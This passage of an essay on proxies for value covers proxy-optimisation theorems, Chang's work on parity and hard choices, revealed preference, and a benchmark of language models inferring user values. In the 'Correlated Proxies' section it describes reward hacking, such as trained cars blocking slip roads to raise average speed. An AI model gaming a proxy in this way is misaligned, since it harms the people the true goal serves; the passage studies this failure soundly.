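Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. They suppose its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and that the squares of these four quantities cannot add up to more than 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers pursue only revenue and engagement, and no quantity can fall below 0, the site ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, true value rose at first but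 ended below its starting point, whichever two quantities the proxy included.

The proof assumes that lowering an omitted feature always frees resources for the proxy, which is sometimes false in real life. A factory owner who cares only about output still has a reason to keep her workers reasonably healthy, because sick workers produce less. Past some point, better health may no longer raise output, and the model then applies to any further spending on it. So a feature omitted from a proxy can still have some protection if the proxy cannot rise without it.

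### When the minimum is worse

Driving a feature to its minimum isn't always a mistake. In another of Neth's examples, the resource limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true value is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y* alone. If neither feature can fall below 0, pursuing the proxy leads to (0, 5), which has a true value of 10. This is the best possible state, because resources always do twice as much good when used for *y* as when used for *x*. To show that pursuing a proxy is harmful, we therefore need reason to think that the omitted features matter enough.

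Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, which Neth calls Compactness, requires that, for any level of value, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. This condition ignores the features' lower limits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds exactly when pursuing any incomplete proxy can reduce value by any amount, provided that some omitted feature can fall low enough.

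The happiness example satisfies Compactness. If beauty could fall to −100, the agent would lower it that far to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the world would be worth about −95.7.

Neth thinks Compactness is the wrong condition for two reasons. It is too weak, because the theorem covers only what would happen if features could fall far enough. If beauty cannot fall below 0, an agent that starts from (2, 2) leaves the world slightly better, even though Compactness holds. It is also too strong, because it rules out any limit on how bad things can get. If we rescale true value in the happiness example to lie between 0 and 1, while keeping the ranking of states the same, Compactness fails. But the agent still gives up all the beauty, and if it starts from (3, 3), it still makes the world worse.

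He proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state where true value is as high as possible, some omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one.

If Minimal Balance holds, the theorem implies that pursuing the proxy to the end never produces the best possible state. The happiness example meets this condition because its best state contains 3.32 units of beauty. But the final state can still be better than the starting one, as it is for the agent that starts from (2, 2).

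If Actual Balance holds, pursuing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. No state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds if the starting state is (3, 3), which is worth 6, but fails if it is (2, 2), which is worth 4. Actual Balance and Minimal Balance both assume less about value than Compactness does. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only a fact about which states are best.

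Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is at least somewhat well-rounded. A department whose papers now have some significance would probably do worse research if its papers had none, however many it published. The condition is much less plausible where things are already very bad. In a famine, a relief agency that tried only to deliver as many calories as possible might give people a monotonous diet, but they would still be far better off than before.

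Actual Balance also comes close to assuming what Neth wants to show. By the theorem, the omitted features will end at their minimum, and Actual Balance adds that for a certain one of them, any state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. To know whether this is true of a particular proxy, someone has to judge how much the omitted features matter, which the model cannot settle. The model is still useful for identifying what to judge, which is how good the world would be with as much of the proxy as possible and as little as possible of everything that competes with it.

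Neth also measures how much value is lost by pursuing a proxy. In the happiness example, the best possible state is worth about 2.4 more than the state the agent reaches. People should discover and pursue true value directly if they can do so at a loss of less than that. If they would lose more, the proxy is the better choice despite its faults, which may be the case for many hiring committees.

### What the theorem leaves open

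The result concerns the long run. It does not establish how long the omitted features take to reach their minimum, or what happens before then. A proxy may do good for years, and someone may change or abandon it before it does harm. Outside events may also stop an agent from pushing a feature to its minimum, but Neth warns against relying on such events, since they could just as easily make things worse.

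The theorem also depends on limited resources. If the agent could always raise happiness without using resources that beauty depends on, it would have no reason to reduce beauty. The theorem is therefore most relevant to agents that have a great deal of control and use everything available to them. Neth argues that proxy failure matters especially for AI because developers optimise systems heavily in training and may deploy them widely.

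The theorem is about goals that leave something out, which matters for Chang's attack on Values Proxy. A feature in the model can be a value, as beauty is in Neth's example. If a government pursued only justice, the model would predict the same kind of failure, even though justice is a value. The theorem wouldn't apply to a complete non-evaluative description such as Kim's D, which would omit nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also begin with King Midas, and they read his wish as incomplete. If they are right, Midas would have done no better by wishing for friendship alone, even though friendship is a value and gold is not.

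Proxies can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that give a small reward for something useful only as a means. For example, a king who valued gold even slightly for itself might never spend it. Suppose that reaching a goal is worth 1,000, but an agent can reach it only once every 200 steps, an average of 5 per step. If the proxy also awards 50 for each step the agent spends at the means, the agent scores highest on the proxy by staying there forever and never reaching the goal, even though the proxy rewards the goal in full.

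### Proxies that work only under ordinary behaviour

People often choose a proxy because they have seen it occur alongside a value, not because it is part of that value. Neth points out that the theorem covers these proxies too, because the proof does not require true value to depend on what the agent pursues. If people care only about *x* and pursue *y* because the two usually rise together, an agent with limited resources will still shift resources from *x* to *y*.

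*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking, the machine-learning name for this type of failure, relative to some ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy. A measure counts as a proxy if it correlates with true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that pursues the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy would have.

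In one example, a few self-driving cars share a simulated motorway with human drivers. The aim is to minimise total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But a system trained to maximise average speed learns to make its cars block the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway then moves freely and average speed goes up, while the drivers on the slip roads wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block a slip road indefinitely, so their ordinary behaviour could not have revealed the problem.

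Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated settings where the proxy correlated with true reward under ordinary behaviour. They trained one system to pursue the proxy alone, and others to pursue it with a penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour. The table gives the true reward for each. Higher numbers are better, and each row has its own scale.

| Setting | Fault in the proxy | Ordinary behaviour | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
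|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Rewards average speed | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic policy | Omits political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses | Puts saving money first | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 |
| Chatbot | Uses a less reliable model of people's preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards standing where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

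In all five settings, pursuing the proxy alone led to worse results than ordinary behaviour, while adding the penalty led to better ones. So the same proxy could do harm or good depending on how far the system departed from the conditions in which the proxy had been a good indicator of value.

They also prove a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and true reward under ordinary behaviour, and let χ² measure how far the new mix of situations and actions differs from the ordinary one. It is 0 when the two are the same. If the agent never does anything that has no chance of happening under ordinary behaviour, then

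improvement in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × [improvement in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)],

where standard deviations under ordinary behaviour are the units for both improvements.

For example, suppose that *r* is 0.8 and that an agent raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 9, true reward may still rise, but the formula guarantees only that it falls by no more than one standard deviation. A perfect correlation would remove the penalty.

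The penalty has to cover the situations an agent brings about as well as its individual choices. In the insulin simulation, a system could give slightly less insulin than usual each time, so that every dose looked almost normal, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Systems penalised only for unusual choices did no better than ordinary behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier attempt by Joar Skalse and colleagues to define a proxy that nobody could hack. Skalse and colleagues found that such a proxy would have to equal the true reward except in scale, which is close to the perfect match that Kim's argument is meant to provide. Hardly any proxy in use could meet that standard, but a proxy that is safe near ordinary behaviour is much easier to find.

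Staying close to ordinary behaviour provides this safety, but it also rules out improvements that would require something very different. If the ordinary behaviour is bad, as it was when Amazon hired mostly men, staying close to it preserves much of what is wrong. The researchers had also written down the true reward, which people can seldom do outside a simulation, and the table reports results for the penalty strength that scored best on it. A hospital that uses cost as a proxy for need, because it cannot measure need directly, has no such score to help it decide how far to trust the proxy.

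## Stand-ins for trade-offs between values

Having a proxy for each value is not the same as having a proxy for what is best overall. A hospital that could measure every patient's need exactly would still have to decide whether to give the last place on its programme to the patient with the greatest need or to a healthier one who would benefit more. A hiring committee with excellent tests of productivity and cooperation would still have to decide whether to hire a brilliant loner or a slower worker who helps everyone else.

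Chang calls this the Tradeoff Problem in her draft and describes two common ways of dealing with it. One is to use a single proxy, such as resemblance to past hires, for both the values and the trade-offs between them. The other is to weight each value, see which candidates rank highest, and adjust the weights until the results look right.

### Fixed weights

Suppose the committee scores candidates from 0 to 4 on productivity (*p*) and cooperation (*c*), written (*p*, *c*). It judges that (4, 1) is better than (3, 3), because someone so productive can run a project alone. It also judges that (1, 3) is better than (2, 1), because less productive people will mostly be helping others. Let *a* be the weight of productivity and *b* the weight of cooperation.

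- If (4, 1) beats (3, 3), then 4*a* + *b* > 3*a* + 3*b*, so *a* > 2*b*.
- If (1, 3) beats (2, 1), then *a* + 3*b* > 2*a* + *b*, so 2*b* > *a*.

No fixed weights can satisfy both conditions, but the formula 7*p* + 5*c* − *pc* fits both verdicts. It gives 29 against 27 for the first pair and 19 against 17 for the second. Its last term makes cooperation matter less as productivity rises. The formula *p*² + 2.5*c* also fits both verdicts, without any interaction between the two values, because it makes each extra point of productivity count for more when productivity is already high.

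These formulas agree about every pair the committee has judged but disagree about others. The first ranks (3, 0) above (0, 4), by 21 to 20, and the second ranks it below, by 9 to 10. This supports Chang's complaint that weights which give attractive results in a small sample may not do so elsewhere. She thinks the method works backwards, because how much productivity matters in general should follow from comparisons between whole candidates. But a committee can respond by judging more pairs and revising its formula, and her complaint doesn't show that no formula would fit.

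### Organic unities and the additive fallacy

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore gave a general reason to distrust sums, which is that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes "organic". His example is someone's consciousness of a beautiful object. He thought this consciousness has great value, although the object has little or none if nobody is conscious of it, and being conscious of something often has little value too. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) gives an example closer to hiring. A football team of mediocre players who coordinate well may defeat a team of brilliant individuals who don't, so a club that scored players separately and signed the highest scorers could end up with the worse team.

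*Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) raises the same question about a person's life. Moore's warning is a reason to doubt the simplest view, that a life's value is the sum of the values of its days. Two lives might contain equally good days in a different order, and many people would prefer the one that gets better.

Moore's view differs from Dancy's holism about reasons because Moore thought a part keeps the same intrinsic value wherever it occurs. He also accepted supervenience, so the argument for a coextensive property can accommodate organic unities.

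Some of them do rule out more than fixed weights. Brown discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes a virtuous person's life better but a vicious person's life worse. Stretching the scale of happiness would not capture this view, because happiness has to raise the value of one life and lower the value of the other. As in the example of the scarf and the drug, the score needs a term for the combination, here of happiness and virtue.

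People often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns him, and the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in euthanasia either. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised arguments of this kind. According to Brown, Kagan objected that they covertly assume that value is additive. But a feature that makes no difference in one setting may make a large difference in another.

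A committee would make the same mistake if it compared two highly productive candidates, found that an extra point of cooperation hardly mattered, and concluded that cooperation hardly matters for anyone. Under the formula 7*p* + 5*c* − *pc*, an extra point of cooperation adds 1 to a candidate's score when her productivity is 4, but adds 4 when her productivity is 1.

Brown argues that additivity is less restrictive than it looks, because it depends on what we count as parts. Suppose that the value of "X and Y" were always the value of X plus the value of Y. Since "X and X" is just X, the value of X would have to be twice itself, and so everything would be worth nothing. The mistake is to count overlapping parts twice. Once we choose parts that don't overlap, an additive score can fit almost any set of verdicts about wholes, including Kant's:

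| Life | Value | Part that only this life lacks | Value of that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | Not being both virtuous and happy | −3 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 2 | Not being both virtuous and unhappy | 1 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 1 | Not being both vicious and unhappy | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | Not being both vicious and happy | 3 |

Each life has every part in the third column except the one in its own row. The virtuous and happy life is therefore worth 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and the other three sums are also correct. But nobody could assign values to these odd parts without first knowing what each whole life is worth, so the method doesn't help the committee, which wanted to derive an overall verdict from separate scores.

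### The small-improvement argument

With enough interaction terms, a formula can reproduce any ranking of a finite number of profiles. Chang's deeper objection is that some options do not fit into a ranking. She denies that if two things are comparable, one must be better or they must be equally good.

In her draft, a firm has to choose between Arun, who is highly productive but poor at solving problems and not much of a team player, and Bing, who is less productive but creative and excellent in a team. Neither seems better overall. To see whether they are equally good, imagine Arun+, who is just like Arun but completes one more order each month. The argument then runs as follows:

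1. Neither Arun nor Bing is better than the other.
2. Arun+ is better than Arun.
3. Arun+ is not better than Bing.
4. Therefore, Arun and Bing are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because if Arun and Bing were equally good, anyone better than Arun would also be better than Bing. Ronald de Sousa used an argument like this about preferences in 1974, and Joseph Raz later applied it to value. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) uses it to argue for a fourth relation, being "on a par".

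If the premises are true, no single score can represent the comparisons. Suppose each candidate's score is a real number and "better" means "has a higher score". By premise 1, neither Arun nor Bing has the higher score, so their scores are equal. By premise 2, Arun+ scores higher than Arun, and so higher than Bing. That makes Arun+ better than Bing, which contradicts premise 3.

We could give each candidate a range instead of a number, and call one candidate better only if her whole range lies above the other's. Arun might then be at exactly 5, Arun+ at exactly 6, and Bing anywhere from 3 to 8. This fits the three premises, but it causes a problem if Bing improves slightly instead. To be better than Bing, Bing+ would need a range entirely above 8, which would also make Bing+ better than Arun. But a small improvement in Bing should not settle the matter either. Chang argues in *Parity, interval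 value, and choice* that no representation of value by intervals is compatible with parity.

Leaving the weights imprecise works better. Suppose productivity counts for between 40 and 60 per cent of the total and cooperation for the rest, and one candidate is better than another only if she scores higher on every weighting in that range. If the scores are linear weighted sums, we need to check only the two ends of the range.

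| Candidate | Scores (*p*, *c*) | Total if productivity counts 40% | Total if productivity counts 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arun | (4, 1) | 2.20 | 2.80 |
| Arun+ | (4.2, 1) | 2.28 | 2.92 |
| Bing | (1, 4) | 2.80 | 2.20 |
| Bing+ | (1, 4.2) | 2.92 | 2.28 |

Arun+ beats Arun on every weighting, and Bing+ beats Bing. But when either version of Arun is compared with either version of Bing, neither wins on every weighting. A computer could easily apply this rule, but someone would still have to decide that 40 and 60 per cent are the right limits, which is an evaluative judgement.

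### Other explanations of hard choices

The table is also compatible with several views on which nothing is on a par. One is that Arun or Bing is better, or they are exactly equal, and we don't know which. Chang replies that even an omniscient god could find two very different lives, as a tax accountant and as a lumberjack, hard to rank. But anyone who believes in a hidden ranking will expect the god to see it. Her other example is more persuasive. Someone tasting jasmine tea and rooibos has authority over which tastes better to her, and may still judge that neither tastes better and that slightly improving one would not make it the better of the two. But people may be unable to detect very small differences in how much they enjoy two things.

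A second explanation is that "better" is vague. There may be no sharp fact about how much productivity counts, just as there is no sharp fact about how many hairs make someone bald. Each exact weighting in the table gives an ordinary ranking and makes one of the premises false. Bing ranks above Arun at 45 per cent and below Arun at 55 per cent, so premise 1 is false at both weightings. At 50 per cent they tie, so premise 1 is true, but Arun+ ranks above Bing, so premise 3 is false. On this view the argument always has a false premise, although it may be indeterminate which one.

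John Broome argued that if it can be vague which of two things is better, then there are no pairs that cannot be ranked. Suppose Arun and Bing cannot be ranked, and Arun then improves in small steps until he is clearly better. Along the way there should be a vague zone in which Bing is definitely not better and it is unclear whether Arun is. But Broome's "collapsing principle" implies that Arun is better in such a case, so the zone could not be vague.

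*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) gives a counterexample to this principle. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is not yet clear whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, but it is unclear whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze. Broome's principle then implies that the statue is heavier, and so that at least some of the crown is already part of it. By the same reasoning, the principle implies that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue, and so that some of the crown is not yet part of it. Both conclusions could be true only if the statue included some but not all of the crown, and it clearly doesn't.

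Chang's own reply to the appeal to vagueness is that we may arbitrarily tighten a definition to settle whether a picture shows a bus, but we should not choose a child's foster home by flipping a coin between definitions of "best interests". This is true, but the vagueness theorist can explain it differently. Tightening "best interests" would determine how the child lives, so people should do it carefully even if the phrase's existing meaning leaves several answers open.

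Raz's explanation is that the options are incomparable. Chang objects that reasons could not then justify choosing one over the other, although people make such choices rationally all the time. In what she calls the chaining argument, Chang also imagines a series of candidates, each slightly less creative than the last, from Bing down to someone so bad that Arun is obviously better. Arun is comparable with the last candidate, and it seems one small difference in creativity could not make two comparable candidates incomparable. Applying this at each step back up the series, she concludes that Arun is comparable with Bing.

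Chang's argument resembles the ancient paradox in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that her argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with" in the same way. *Parity and Comparability* objects to the assumption that a small difference cannot make comparable candidates incomparable. Someone who believes in incomparability has little reason to accept this assumption, since on her view the series must pass from comparable to incomparable candidates somewhere.

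Dorr and colleagues defend the remaining option, that for any two things "better" applies to, either one is better or they are equally good. They think this is part of the logic of all comparative expressions. From "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. If the papers were on a par or incomparable, the first statement would be true and the second false. The inference feels equally safe with "admire more" and "dance more beautifully", and even with invented adjectives. They argue that the best explanation is that full comparability is valid. The small-improvement argument is also valid, so if they are right, at least one of its premises is false in every case.

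Another of their arguments uses the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Incomparable candidates must then fall on the same side of the line between good and not good, wherever that line is. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to arguments from this principle and maintains that incomparability is possible.

The linguistic evidence about the word "better" is impressive, but its implications for the committee are less clear. Dorr and colleagues accept that people can give "stronger than" a technical meaning that leaves some pairs unranked. Chang could likewise say that a relation such as "better on every reasonable weighting" is what matters in choosing, whatever the English word "better" means. The firm's reasons might then fail to favour either candidate, even if "better" never leaves two candidates unranked.

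### Whether parity rules out a match

Parity would not refute the argument that every value has a coextensive non-normative property. If Arun and Bing are on a par, it would be very strange if two candidates exactly like them, applying to an exactly similar firm, were not. So "on a par with" seems to supervene on base facts as much as "better than" does, and by the version of Kim's argument that covers relations, each relation has a matching list.

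A clerk with these lists could classify pairs of candidates as better, worse, equally good or on a par. If the vagueness theorist is right, some pairs won't clearly fit any of the first three categories, and the clerk will need a category for unclear cases. In either case, the clerk loses only the convenience of giving each candidate a single number.

Chang comes close to accepting this in a note to her draft. She says people could never know the enormous disjunctions that match evaluative properties, if any exist, but a future AI might be able to keep track of them. The AI would need a disjunction for every evaluative property and a way to handle trade-offs between the properties. It could then pursue whichever disjuncts applied in its circumstances. She thinks this possibility is too remote to save Values Proxy for now. Her view is reasonable, but it makes the failure of proxies depend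 on what anyone can know and compute.

### Commitment as a source of value

Chang thinks a rational person can respond in two ways to options on a par. She can commit, by putting herself behind some feature of one option, or drift, by choosing an option for good reasons without standing behind it. In Chang's example, someone must choose a partner from Tom, Dick and Harry, who are on a par. By committing to Harry, she can make it true that he is the best partner for her. If she drifts into a life with him, he remains on a par with the others, and she may have good reason to reconsider if Tom shows interest.

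Chang and her colleagues are designing a system, the Parity Model, that would flag Arun and Bing as a hard choice and leave it to the committee. Oxford's Faculty of Law describes this as a one-year project using simplified models. In the draft, if the committee commits to productivity, the system makes the smallest adjustment that puts Arun ahead while preserving the rankings it has already given. It then uses the new setting for later applicants. In the example above, the system might do this by moving the range for productivity from 40–60 per cent to 51–71 per cent. The change also affects applicants whom nobody has considered yet:

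| Pair and scores (*p*, *c*) | Productivity counts 40–60% | Productivity counts 51–71% |
|---|---|---|
| Arun (4, 1) and Bing (1, 4) | Hard choice | Arun is better |
| Charlie (3, 2) and Delicia (2, 3) | Hard choice | Charlie is better |
| Ebo (2, 4) and Frances (3, 2) | Ebo is better | Hard choice |

Chang uses these later applicants to argue that the commitment has to be real. Suppose the committee only pretends to commit to productivity. The system will then rank Charlie above Delicia and treat Ebo and Frances as a hard choice, but by the committee's actual values, Charlie and Delicia are on a par and Ebo is clearly better than Frances. A correct prediction could cause the same errors. If the system predicts that the committee *would* commit to productivity if asked, and therefore never asks, nobody has committed and the old range still applies.

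If commitments create value, this argument seems right. The fact that someone would commit does not mean that she has committed. A bank cannot charge a customer interest on a loan just because it correctly predicts that she would accept it. But if the system can predict which candidate the committee *will* commit to tomorrow, it can identify today which candidate will be best tomorrow. Chang allows that a perfect predictor would need to pause only long enough for people to make their commitments.

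It is more doubtful that commitments create value in the way Chang describes. When someone commits to Harry, they usually make plans together and he comes to rely on her, which gives her ordinary reasons to stay. Chang claims that the act of will can add value by itself, before it has any such effects. She limits this power to options that are already on a par, so people could not make a foolish choice good, such as hiring a terrible candidate, just by committing to it. Even so, it is hard to believe that Arun would be the better candidate for an hour if the committee committed to productivity at ten o'clock and changed its mind at eleven.

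She has another reason for leaving hard choices to people, which does not depend on this claim. In the Cherwell interview *Ruth Chang*, she compares letting AI make such choices to letting one's parents make them. The parents may choose a perfectly good career, but their child gives up part of her agency.

Even if commitments create value, they can still belong to the base. A committee's commitment to productivity on Tuesday is a non-normative fact about what some people did and thought, just as the sommeliers' ratings were. If two firms were alike in every base respect, including their commitments, the same candidate would still have to be best for both. The matching lists would therefore need entries that mention commitments. Those entries would have to be restricted to options on a par, but this restriction can also be stated in base terms, because parity has its own matching list.

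Commitments do mean a proxy has to draw on facts about the firm as well as the applicants. A score that worked perfectly for one firm could fail at another with the same vacancy and applicants, or at the first firm after its next commitment. Chang holds that reasons cannot guide which commitment someone makes, so it may be impossible to work out the right weights in advance from the reasons for choosing each candidate.

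Records of past choices may not reveal the commitments either. Suppose two firms that began with the same values both hire Arun, but one firm's committee commits to productivity and the other's drifts. Their records look the same, but when Charlie and Delicia apply, Charlie is the better candidate for the first firm, while the two are on a par for the second.

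## Choices, preferences and judgements as evidence of value

Two firms with identical hiring records can differ in what they value, because a record of choices leaves out why the firms made them. To infer a value from a choice, an observer has to make assumptions about what the person knew, what else she could have done and how she makes decisions. People's stated preferences and their judgements of what is good are also observable facts, but an observer needs further assumptions to infer values from them.

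### What a choice reveals

Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from a choice. Paul Samuelson developed the idea in the 1930s and 1940s. In its simplest version, a person who takes one thing when she could have had another prefers the thing she took. This let economists study what people buy without guessing what goes on in their minds.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued that we often cannot interpret choices without looking beyond them. In one of his examples, a guest at a dinner party declines the only apple in the fruit basket because it would be rude to take the last one. She would have taken one if there had been two. If we infer her preferences from her choices alone, she prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. But her values are the same in both cases, since she likes apples and doesn't want to be rude.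 An observer could make her choices consistent by describing the option she declined as "taking the last apple", but he would have to know that this difference matters to her.

People also choose without knowing all their options. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe a woman, Alice, who wants a cup of coffee. She much prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. Alice doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows every route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

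Some invented numbers show how much depends on this assumption. Suppose half of all customers prefer the bakery, and one customer in five knows about the unlocked building, whichever place they prefer. Of every 100 customers, the 50 who prefer fast food go to the restaurant, and so do 40 of the 50 who prefer the bakery. So 40 of the restaurant's 90 customers, or 44 per cent, prefer the bakery. Seeing Alice at the restaurant should therefore lower the probability that she prefers the bakery only from 50 to 44 per cent. Someone who assumed that everyone knew about the building would lower it to zero.

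Rane and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes with shortcuts that some walkers had not noticed. In the hardest case, the walker reached her preferred goal in only one maze out of three, because reaching it in the other two required a shortcut she had not noticed. A system built on the assumption that she knew about the shortcuts inferred with high confidence that she preferred the other goal. A second system, which allowed for the possibility that she had not noticed them, identified her preference correctly. The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people, whose answers were much closer to the second system's. But its designers had specified what the walker might have missed, and nobody could give a system a complete list of the things Alice might not know.

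### Many values behind the same behaviour

People act out of habit, give in to temptation and make mistakes. An observer therefore has to infer both what a person values and how she gets from her values to her choices. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that an observer cannot separate the two using behaviour alone.

The problem already arises in a formula that AI researchers often use to model choice. If U(A) and U(B) are the values a person places on two options, then

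probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[U(A) − U(B)])).

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses what she values more. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β increases she chooses the better option more and more often. Suppose a man has tea rather than coffee on 73 per cent of mornings. At least three explanations fit:

| Value of tea minus value of coffee | β | Chance of choosing tea |
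|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | 73% |

In the first two rows he likes tea more, and the rows differ only in how much he likes it and how reliably he acts on that preference. In the third he likes coffee more but tends to choose whatever he likes less. Observing him for another thousand mornings would not help tell the rows apart, because all three predict the same choices.

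Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers a person's behaviour in every possible situation. One explanation is that the person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what he does. Another is that he values the opposite and always fails to get it. A third is that he values nothing, and his decision procedure produces these actions anyway.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't exclude these absurd explanations by preferring the simplest one. Any pair of values and decision procedure that fits the man's behaviour is enough to generate it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each absurd pair is little more than that description plus a short instruction, such as "value doing this", so it is about as simple as any explanation could be. The sensible explanation, that he likes tea but sometimes forgets to buy it, may well be more complicated,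 because it also has to specify which of his actions were mistakes.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that observers may solve the problem by treating people as "resource-rational", meaning that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. This assumption rules out a man who always pursues what he dislikes, but allows for a tired man who buys the wrong tin. It also makes a preference for simple explanations more useful, because once the observer has limited how people might make decisions, "he likes tea more than coffee" is a much shorter account of a man's values than a list of everything he has ever drunk.

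This seems a sensible way to interpret most people, and is roughly how we interpret our friends. But the man's behaviour cannot confirm the assumption, because it fits the absurd explanations equally well. What the man cares about is a psychological fact, so the problem does not come from a gap between facts and values.

Asking a person what she wants would help in practice. Stuart Russell and his colleagues have designed systems that start out uncertain about what a person wants and learn by interacting with her. Chang objects that such a system will at some point decide it has learned enough, and it may still be wrong. Someone who says she wants to go to the shop probably doesn't mean every day, and she cannot list every restriction of this kind. A system could reduce this danger by never becoming completely certain. Even so, the user's answers are further behaviour that the system has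 to interpret, and to learn from them it must assume that she usually tries to answer truthfully.

### What people say they prefer

If Alice said that she preferred the bakery, the observer would learn what he could not tell from her route. He would have to assume that she was sincere and knew her own mind, and he would have to know what she meant by "preferred". As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, preferring something can mean being disposed to choose it, liking it more, or judging it better all things considered. Someone on a diet might like the pastry more, judge the fruit to be better, and be equally likely to order either.

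What people say can also differ from what they do. Li cites a study by the sociologist Richard LaPiere, who travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple in the early 1930s. Only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to ask these businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than nine in ten of those that replied said no.

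Neither the businesses' behaviour nor their letters show whether anyone there cared about treating guests equally. A clerk might have served the couple because refusing them in person was embarrassing, or because they were with a white man. The manager who answered the letter might have been stating a policy that he thought white customers expected.

We need a further step to infer what would be good for a person. Economists often measure welfare by how far people's preferences are satisfied. Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson argued in 2009 that economists can do this without claiming that welfare *consists in* satisfied preferences. If people mostly try to benefit themselves and are good judges of what will benefit them, their preferences are evidence of what is good for them.

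Suppose a man prefers the glass of water on the left to the one on the right, not knowing that the left one is contaminated. If welfare consisted in satisfying the preferences he actually has, drinking from the left glass would be good for him at least in that respect. If his preference is only evidence of what is good for him, then preferences like his are usually good evidence, but here a laboratory test outweighs it. The evidential view also explains why we learn little about a woman's own welfare from her decision to donate a kidney to a stranger. She knows what she is doing, but she isn't trying to benefit herself.

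Sen's work on poverty raises a more difficult case. People sometimes adapt their preferences to what they can get. A girl whose family would never let her go to school may come to say that she doesn't want to. If she would say this whether or not school would be good for her, her saying it is hardly any evidence either way. But outsiders can be too ready to dismiss other people's preferences on these grounds. They would have better reason to dismiss the girl's if similar girls usually chose school when it became available and were glad afterwards.

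On this view, nobody can decide how much weight to give a preference without some idea of what is good for people. Hausman and McPherson's conditions already require such an idea, because calling someone a good judge of her own interests means evaluating her judgement. An economist who uses market prices to measure welfare therefore relies on a value judgement about shoppers, which may be reasonable for groceries but much less so for cigarettes.

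### When a value and a surface feature go together

Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain her treatment, even if she has to wait longer. By coincidence, all these doctors specialise in family medicine. An assistant that has seen only her choices might conclude that she values understanding her options, or that she likes family doctors. Both conclusions fit every choice, but they would lead the assistant to recommend different surgeons.

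Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, built a test around this example. They took eleven values, including justice, avoiding harm and tradition, and 20 pairs of superficial features, such as formal and informal forms of address. Crowdworkers had rated the features as shallow and fairly neutral. Each test then had two stages:

1. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, in which a value and a feature always go together. For example, the user always chooses a tool that avoids harm and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and never changes.
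2. The model predicts the user's next choice after the features have swapped places. One tool now avoids harm but never changes, and the other corrects past errors but adapts to its users.

The score is the share of predictions that follow the value. A model that always follows the value scores 1, one that always follows the feature scores 0, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all released in 2024 or 2025, and collected 104,725 usable answers. The average score was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. Scores also varied by value, from well below 0.30 for keeping faith with people to 0.51 for tradition.

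In a follow-up experiment, telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the average to only 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning kept mentioning the superficial features.

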